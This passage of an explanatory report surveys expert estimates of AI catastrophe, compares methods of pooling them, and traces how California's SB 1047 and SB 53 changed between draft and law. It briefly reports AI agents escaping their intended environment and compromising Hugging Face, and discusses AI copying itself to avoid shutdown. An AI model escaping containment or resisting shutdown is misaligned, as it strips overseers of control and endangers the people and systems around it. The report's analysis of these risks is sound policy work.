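| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 12% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction, by 2100 | 3% |
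| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% |

The tournament's experts gave a higher figure in 2022 than the panel's experts gave in 2026, even when the panel considered rapid progress. The two groups contain different people, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried.

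Researchers' answers also depend on the form of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked directly for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, the mean was about 16%. They also asked everyone to divide 100% among five outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. Extinction was only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so if anything the second figure should have been higher. Perhaps people give a smaller number when they also have to assign probabilities to the alternatives.

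AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed that the threat exists, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the medians are too high. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how those who didn't respond would have answered.

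### Two camps or a continuum?

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of the 1,321 researchers who received AI Impacts' most general question about extinction. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%, about three times the median. These answers look more like a single group with a long upper tail than two opposing camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, nevertheless describes the debate as turning tribal, and people online increasingly call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists".

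The distribution is lopsided, but many experts fall in the middle rather than in two clusters, one near zero and a smaller one near 50%. On the question about five outcomes, 58% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so about a fifth gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. Optimism and worry also overlap. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

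Most estimates that reach the news come from the high end of the range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eight well-known figures, from Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20% to Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. None of the eight is below the researchers' median of 5%, probably because people who think the risk is negligible seldom publish a number for it. The estimates also refer to different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10–25% chance that something "goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", which could happen without everyone dying.

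US national security practitioners have a similar range of views. In a survey, 40% of those who responded saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*.

### Does an expert's employer predict the answer?

Some of the highest estimates come from inside frontier developers, even though strict rules would cost these companies money. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) identifies him as Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, and collects higher estimates.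 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

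Journalists noticed these individuals because of what they said. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing it. They did not ask for a pause, and the letter gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it. Employees who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign, so the letter can't show what most employees think.

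*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) compared company and university researchers more directly, but 182 invitations led to only 25 interviews. The interviews covered AI that does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

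Where researchers work may therefore predict what they believe, but in the opposite direction from the one a legislator would guess. Company researchers see unreleased models before anyone else. They may also have joined because they already thought AI would become very powerful, or have become used to promoting it to investors. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Someone who expects explosive growth also doesn't necessarily expect it to end badly.

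A trade association's position on a bill is poor evidence of what its members' engineers believe. Holm may honestly believe his 0.1% figure, but it would be a mistake to assume that people who work in the industry share it.

Opinion may also be shifting towards slower development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said that faster progress would. The two surveys asked different questions, so the shift may be smaller than it looks.

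### What kept the two sides apart?

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. They also recruited eleven safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so severe that, for example, fewer than a million people would be alive for the next million years.

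The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing on an online forum and meeting opponents one to one by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate caused little of even that small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. When the project ended, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%, so the groups did not overlap. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap is not evidence that experts in general form two camps.

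Other adversarial collaborators seem to change their views more often, by their own account. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. Disagreement about the near future was not the main obstacle either. The participants and organizers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the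 gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the other group from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Both groups also expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that lead to extinction, thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, and expected society to respond better.

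In their forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while their opponents started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in practice.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is the sort of demonstration that the sceptics had said would count, though it isn't the event described in the METR question. The expert panel's forecasts date from just before the incident.

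The two groups nearly agreed about the longer term. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters in the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity and a collapse in well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a disaster would come this century, which matters a good deal to someone writing a law now.

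### One pair of estimates, two averages

Suppose a legislator wants to pool the final medians of 0.12% and 20%. The formula for the arithmetic, or ordinary, mean is:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

This gives (0.12% + 20%) ÷ 2, or about 10.1%. The other common formula works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It multiplies the experts' odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

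odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

The two groups' odds are about 0.0012 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0003, and the square root of that is 0.0173, which converts to a pooled probability of 1.7%. Averaging the two groups' probabilities directly gives about 10%, roughly six times as high. Both methods give the groups equal weight, but the choice between them could change how strict a rule the same experts seem to support.

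The geometric mean of the probabilities, used for Ruiz and Holm, would give 1.5%. But the same method gives 89.4% for the chance of *no* catastrophe (from 99.88% and 80%), so the two pooled figures add up to only 91%. When the geometric mean is taken of the odds instead, they always add up to 100%.

The average also depends on whether each group is represented by its median or its mean. The 0.12% and 20% figures are medians. The groups' means were 0.46% and 23.8%, and because the groups were the same size, the arithmetic mean of all 22 people is 12.1%.

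The best argument for the arithmetic mean applies when a legislator thinks one of the two groups has the right picture of the world but can't tell which. If she gives each an even chance, as she should, the only figure consistent with her beliefs is half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, or about 10.1%.

The arithmetic mean also gives the same total when experts split the risk into parts. Suppose Ruiz divides his 10% into a 9% chance that people lose control of AI and a 1% chance that someone misuses it, while Holm divides his 0.1% evenly. The arithmetic means of the parts are 4.525% and 0.525%, which add up to 5.05%, the mean of the totals. With the geometric mean of odds, the parts are 0.70% and 0.22%, which add up to 0.92%, but pooling the totals gives 1.04%. A legislator using the geometric mean could therefore get a lower estimate by asking the experts to split the risk into more parts.

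The formula also can't handle answers of 0% or 100%, which some of AI Impacts' respondents gave. A single 0% makes the pooled probability zero however many people disagree, and if anyone else has answered 100%, the formula gives no result. Very small estimates have nearly as much influence. One sceptic's final estimate in the 2023 project was 0.0001%, and pooling that with 20% gives 0.05%.

Defenders of the geometric mean reply that small estimates ought to have influence. Someone who says 0.12% instead of 1% is making a much stronger claim, just as someone who says 99.88% instead of 99% is. But either change hardly affects the arithmetic mean, which is why Holm could barely move it by exaggerating.

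They can also point to how the two formulas handle new evidence. If everyone agrees that a test result is ten times more likely when a catastrophe is coming than when it isn't, the standard rule for updating probabilities is that everyone should multiply their odds by ten. This takes the sceptics to 1.2% and the concerned group to 71%, with an arithmetic mean of 36%. But a legislator who had averaged their estimates before the test, and then multiplied the odds of her 10.1% by ten, would reach 53%. Her result depends on whether she averages before or after the test. With the geometric mean of odds, she would reach 15% either way.

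No formula has all these virtues, so the choice depends on why the legislator thinks the experts disagree. The arithmetic mean suits a legislator who believes that one side is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean of odds suits one who believes that each side holds part of the evidence and has weighed it sensibly, so that a confident "almost never" is informative. The first description seems to fit the 2023 project better, because the two groups still had incompatible pictures of how the world works after sharing their evidence for eight weeks.

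### Why average at all?

There is a good statistical case for averaging expert forecasts. Suppose Ruiz predicts that a state will record 90 serious AI accidents next year and Holm predicts 30, so the mean is 60. The legislator could use the mean, or toss a coin to decide which of them to trust.

| Accidents recorded | Ruiz's error | Holm's error | Average error from tossing a coin | Error of the mean |
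|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The mean of the two forecasts is always at least as accurate as picking one expert by coin flip would be on average. In the first two rows, the truth lies between the forecasts, so the experts' errors partly cancel and the mean is more accurate than the coin flip. In the first row, it is also more accurate than either expert. When both forecasts are too high, the errors don't cancel, and the mean does exactly as well as the coin flip.

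The psychologists Richard Larrick and Jack Soll call it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. In their experiments, many people wrongly assumed that the average of two judges' estimates would be only as accurate as the average judge. Their work also suggests picking one expert instead of averaging when that expert is much more accurate than the other and the person choosing can tell which is which. In the second row of the table, a legislator who knew that Holm had the better record should have ignored Ruiz.

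Nobody has that kind of record on AI catastrophe. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that usually closed within about a year, and Rosenberg and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much superforecasters' accuracy declines on forecasts that span many decades.

Bracketing also doesn't settle which average to use. If the true risk is 2%, picking one of the two groups at random would be wrong by 9.9 percentage points on average, the arithmetic mean by 8.1, and the geometric mean of odds by only 0.3. If the true risk is 15%, picking at random is again wrong by 9.9 points on average, but the arithmetic mean is wrong by 4.9 and the geometric mean of odds by 13.3, so the guarantee in the table applies only to the arithmetic mean.

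### Should equally good experts meet halfway?

Philosophers have also asked how much weight experts should give each other's opinions. David Christensen imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. It would be odd for the first friend to stay confident in $43 merely because it is her answer. Adam Elga has defended the equal-weight view, which holds that when two equally reliable and equally informed people disagree, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own.

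The main objection, pressed by Thomas Kelly, is that the equal-weight view makes people ignore the evidence. If the first friend added correctly, the bill supports $43, and the other's mistake doesn't change what is printed on it. Yet under this view, good and bad reasoning count the same once the two people compare answers.

This objection is stronger for an expert than for a legislator. Ruiz can recheck his own argument, and perhaps he should hold to it if he finds no error. A legislator who can't follow either argument is more like a third friend who never saw the bill and has only the other two's answers. But if she has staff who can check the reasoning, she should have them do it.

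The view also applies only between equals, and people who disagree on a large subject may not see each other as equals. Elga notes that opponents in a debate such as the one over abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each has reason to think the other less reliable on the whole topic. The sceptics and the concerned group were in a similar position, because each thought the other trusted the wrong kind of evidence.

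A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann may make their disagreement look irrational. Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities must reach the same conclusion if each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. It was plainly false in the 2023 project, where one side started from the slow pace of history and the other from the fate of the large mammals.

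A legislator who accepts the equal-weight view still has to choose a formula, because the formulas that produce 10.1% and 1.7% both weight the two groups equally.

### When the experts share a mistake

Averaging fails when everyone errs in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, but an OpenAI model did it in 2025, as Field and colleagues note. The mean of the two forecasts was wrong by seven and a half years, no better than choosing one of them at random, while the experts' forecast was wrong by five. A legislator who averaged the two would have had no sign that both groups had underestimated the speed of progress.

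Adding more experts doesn't help much if they have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues. If the typical error of one expert is *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the mean of *n* experts is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

When experts' errors are independent, *r* is 0 and averaging ten experts cuts the error by 68%. When *r* is 0.5, averaging ten cuts it by 26% and averaging a thousand cuts it by only 29%. AI experts' errors are likely to be correlated in this way. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for either group, one of the most informative events would be its own peers changing their minds.

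In an extreme case, Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question about extinction. Their mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. If the models were independent experts without a common bias, their average would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But they were trained on overlapping collections of text, which probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. A legislator who asked five chatbots for a second opinion would therefore mostly get the results of the old surveys. Kauk concludes that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

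Biased experts can distort an average as much as experts whose opinions aren't independent of each other. Opposite biases cancel only if they are the same size, as the appraisers' did when the judge tolerated equal exaggeration from both. No formula can correct the average of a group that one side selected, and anyone who decides which experts a committee hears can control the average of their views.

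For these reasons, some analysts would rather not produce a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares AI risk to a die with some hidden faces. One face has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and nothing known about the die favours the midpoint. A committee could ask Ruiz and Holm for the lowest risk that the evidence supports and the highest that it allows. They might agree on one of the two figures.

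## How did California's AI bills change between draft and law?

California's legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic risks from AI, both written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a much milder one, SB 53, a year later.

SB 1047 appears to split the difference. On 21 August 2024, after the main amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill seemed to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", because legislators had adopted many of the company's amendments and left out many others. Anthropic was describing the bill as a whole, so each change still needs to be checked separately.

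A compromise halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's version was less than halfway to the position of developers who opposed the bill. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that OpenAI opposed it and wanted Congress to regulate AI instead. Suppose no law scores 0, the original bill scores 1 and Anthropic's version scores 0.4. A bill halfway between the original and Anthropic's version then scores 0.7, while a bill halfway between the original and no law scores 0.5.

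### SB 1047 before August

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions before the bill reached Newsom. The 3 July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

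Simon Last, co-founder of the software company Notion, defended the bill in the *Los Angeles Times* by comparing it to safety testing for cars and medicines. Paul Lekas, of a software trade association, replied in the same paper that developers can't foresee and prevent every misuse of a model, and that there is no agreed way to measure the risk. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment.

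Anthropic (2024) took a position between the two sides, promising on 23 July to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted companies to publish safety plans but decide for themselves what went into them. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so a state agency might prescribe the wrong ones.

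Under a rule like that, a legislature wouldn't have to choose between Ruiz's 10% and Holm's 0.1%. Each company would act on its own estimate of the risk and pay if it was wrong. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so a developer who feared only bankruptcy would still take too few precautions.

### What changed in August 2024?

Wiener's main amendments came on 15 August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributes them to talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. He rarely says who asked for a particular change, so an amendment that matches Anthropic's letter shows what Anthropic got, but not that the letter caused the change.

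The July draft would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue safety standards and review developers' annual reports. Anthropic opposed creating such a body, and other critics worried about bureaucracy. Legislators removed the division but gave its three main powers to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. They also kept the division's planned oversight board and enlarged it from five members to nine. Anthropic therefore got only part of what it wanted, and the state gained power over audits, because the agency's rules would bind auditors, while the division could only have issued guidance.

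Anthropic objected mainly to penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Under the July draft, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. Anthropic proposed letting the state act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The final text limited these fines to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that imminently threatened public safety. Anthropic arguably got more than it had asked for on fines, since a company that never wrote a plan would owe nothing until harm occurred or was imminent.

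By contrast, legislators loosened the bill's limits on court orders. The July version would have let a judge order a developer to change or shut down a model only if it had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text omitted that limit, along with any explicit mention of shutting down or deleting models. Calvin points out that California courts already require a threat of irreparable injury before they issue these orders. Anthropic still objected that the attorney general could use such orders to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred.

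The standard of care changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that would. Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence cases, where courts compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that developers already owe this duty by law. Legislators also adopted Anthropic's suggestion that courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan. But the duty still applied before anything went wrong, whereas Anthropic wanted the state to judge a plan's quality only after a catastrophe.

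Anthropic got everything it asked for on perjury. The July version of the bill required a senior executive to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The August version required a statement of compliance instead and created no new criminal penalty. Advocates gave up little, because existing law already covered false documents sent to public agencies.

Open-source developers were particularly interested in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on more data to adjust it. Under the July version, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model took on a developer's duties, and the new division could change that threshold from 2027. Legislators added a $10 million floor that no agency could change. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so the floor would have exempted nobody at first. It would have begun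 to exempt people once computing prices fell by more than two-thirds, or if the agency lowered the threshold far enough.

Anthropic had asked for a floor of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a $100 million model, that equals the legislature's $10 million floor, so the position index is 0. For a $1 billion model, Anthropic's floor would have been $100 million, and the legislature's floor scores 0.9 if the July draft's missing floor counts as zero. Anthropic therefore got all of the floor it asked for on the cheaper model, but only a tenth of it on the more expensive one.

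Legislators refused to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. They also kept a rule that cloud companies must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. They made one requirement stricter than in the July draft by starting yearly independent audits in 2026 instead of 2028. Averaging the July draft and Anthropic's letter would not have produced an earlier start date. Perhaps advocates accepted the loss of the division in return for earlier private audits, but Calvin mentions no such trade.

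| Provision | July 2024 draft | Anthropic's request | Bill as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | None | Existing agency and a board | Narrowed |
| Large fines on developers before harm | For any violation | For a few violations | Only for an imminent threat | Narrowed |
| Standard of care | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care, judged after a catastrophe | Reasonable care | Narrowed |
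| Perjury | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| Fine-tuning floor | None | $10 million or 10% of model's cost | $10 million | 0 to 0.9 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 1 |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | Yes | Kept |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | No request | From 2026 | Kept, two years earlier |

Anthropic's July letter requested six major changes and some minor ones. Legislators made two of the six almost exactly as requested: they changed the clause on the quality of safety plans and removed a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. They made two others in part, by narrowing enforcement and removing the division. They did little about the last two, on cloud customers and whistleblowers. If these outcomes are scored 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5. Anthropic's "halfway" is accurate as an average, although legislators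 compromised on only two of the six changes.

The amendments won over few opponents. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill worked. Nancy Pelosi opposed it too, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought it would hurt smaller developers. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, considered the bill modest. Kohler and Klaus report that many of its duties matched what the large developers had already promised to do voluntarily.

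### Why did Newsom veto SB 1047?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his veto message, in which he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and said he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it held large models to strict standards even in their most basic uses. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

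A smaller fine would not have met any of these objections. Newsom seemed to want a law that covered more models but fewer of their uses, so making the whole bill weaker or stricter would not have given him both.

Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 makes it doubtful that model size was his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 also covers only models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and its main duties fall only on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom may have worried less about false security when the law demanded less. Industry pressure may also have influenced him more than he admitted in his veto message. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organizations had registered their opposition to SB 1047.

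### The working group and the new bill

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group of experts led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders assess the risks, and that lawmakers consider wider protection for whistleblowers.

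Ruiz and Holm could both support much of this. Both should want to know what the companies' tests find, because the results might show whose estimate is closer to the truth. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, called such disclosure rules "evidence-generating policy". They let a legislature postpone choosing between the two experts' estimates, which is safe only if the evidence arrives before a catastrophe and somebody acts on it.

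In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, which already included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the bill would now require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. Wiener said the bill struck "the right balance" between innovation and guardrails.

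A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stronger in most respects. It required developers to warn the authorities of imminent danger within 24 hours and to undergo yearly independent audits, which would start in 2030 because there were still few qualified auditors. It filled a blank in the text with a scale of fines. It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later said of the threshold, "We had to pick a number." The committee made one concession to small companies by exempting developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

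### The late amendments to SB 53

By 5 September, legislators had removed or weakened much of this. The table compares the bill after the July committee hearing with the law Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York later borrowed much of that law.

| Provision | After the July 2025 hearing | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | 0.1 or less |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Dropped |
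| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | Kept |
| Warning of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | Kept |
| Reports of stolen models | Always | Only after death or injury | Narrowed |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Narrowed |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state | Narrowed |
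| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Narrowed |

The fine ended up at $1 million, far below the midpoint, which would have been at least $5 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, but they didn't name a figure they would accept. The index is 0.1 if they wanted no fine, and lower if they would have accepted a small one.

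The state can impose the $1 million fine when a developer fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own safety plan, whether or not anyone is hurt. That makes it misleading to divide the fine by the 50 casualties that define a catastrophe, as the Public Press does to get $20,000 a life. Victims could still sue under the negligence law that Kohler and Klaus describe. SB 1047's fines would have been at least ten times larger, but mostly for violations that had caused harm or were about to.

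Legislators dropped the audits even though outside assessment was among the working group's main recommendations and the committee had argued in July that developers shouldn't assess themselves. The audits' 2030 start date was already a compromise with people who thought the auditing industry was too young.

SB 53's 15-day deadline is the one Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 in 2024 and failed to get. On a scale where 0 is Anthropic's requested 15 days and 1 is the 3 days SB 1047 required, SB 53's deadline scores 0. SB 53 also requires a warning of imminent danger within a day, which is stricter than anything in SB 1047 and scores about 1.2.

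Critics care more about which incidents developers must report. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals them can train away the model's safeguards. The July bill required developers to report any such theft, but the law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute objects that the theft itself should alarm the authorities because it makes later harm possible. Her objection seems right, since a report made after an injury can't help prevent it.

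Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, another change that Anthropic had wanted in 2024. According to the committee's September analysis, outsiders who test or audit a model therefore have no protection under the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) harshly criticizes the result. The trade groups thought the rules still went too far, because California already protected employees who report illegal or unsafe conduct.

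Developers lost on some points. The trade groups asked that developers get 60 days to correct a violation before the state could fine them, but the request failed. Legislators also removed a 30-day grace period for minor violations that the July committee had added. The groups also wanted the law to cover some small developers, and quoted the working group's warning that a small company can build a dangerous model. Newsom had raised the same concern among his objections to SB 1047, but legislators had moved further from addressing it by raising the revenue threshold.

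### Averaging, a new kind of law, or a veto?

The two bills differed most in what they required of developers. SB 1047 required reasonable care and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their precautions and follow them as described. The law does not set a standard for those precautions, so a company could comply with a weak plan.

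In August 2024, Anthropic warned Newsom that if the law required only disclosure, companies could announce very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. It also wanted something stronger, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their commitments but does little to make them commit to strong practices. If Anthropic represents the developers, the law scores below 0 on liability. Yet Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and cited the lessons of SB 1047, so it may have decided that a weak law was better than another veto.

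The two bills show little sign of averaging. Their scores come close to 0.5 only when unlike provisions are added together. This is thin evidence because few provisions have a scale, but the shift from liability to disclosure is also hard to explain as an average. Neither Newsom nor Wiener publicly justified a provision by combining experts' estimates of the risk.

Bargaining under a veto fits the changes better. In the simple model, a sponsor who knows what the governor will accept never sends a bill the governor will reject. Wiener may have misjudged Newsom in 2024, or wanted to make him decide in public. In 2025 Wiener knew more, built his bill on the report Newsom had commissioned, and dropped the liability rules. According to Mebust, the governor's office took part in the discussions that led to the late amendments, as did technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

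But Wiener also asked for less in 2025 than in 2024, so legislators who averaged demands would have passed a weaker law for that reason alone. Bargaining also doesn't fully explain what happened to the audits. They followed the advice of Newsom's own experts, so he had no obvious reason to reject them, and the objection may have come from companies or other legislators. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, more than the two thirds needed to override a veto. But the governor's office had helped shape that bill, and the same members might not have defied him over a stricter one.

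The Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had requested each late change, and a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. It is therefore impossible to tell whether $1 million was the most Newsom would sign, the least Wiener would accept, or another number chosen only because someone had to pick one.

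## Did New York's RAISE Act end up halfway?

Almost none of the provisions in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up near the midpoint between the legislature's version and the governor's. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of California's SB 53. Comparing the final law with those two texts shows which side won each provision, which makes New York's record clearer than California's.

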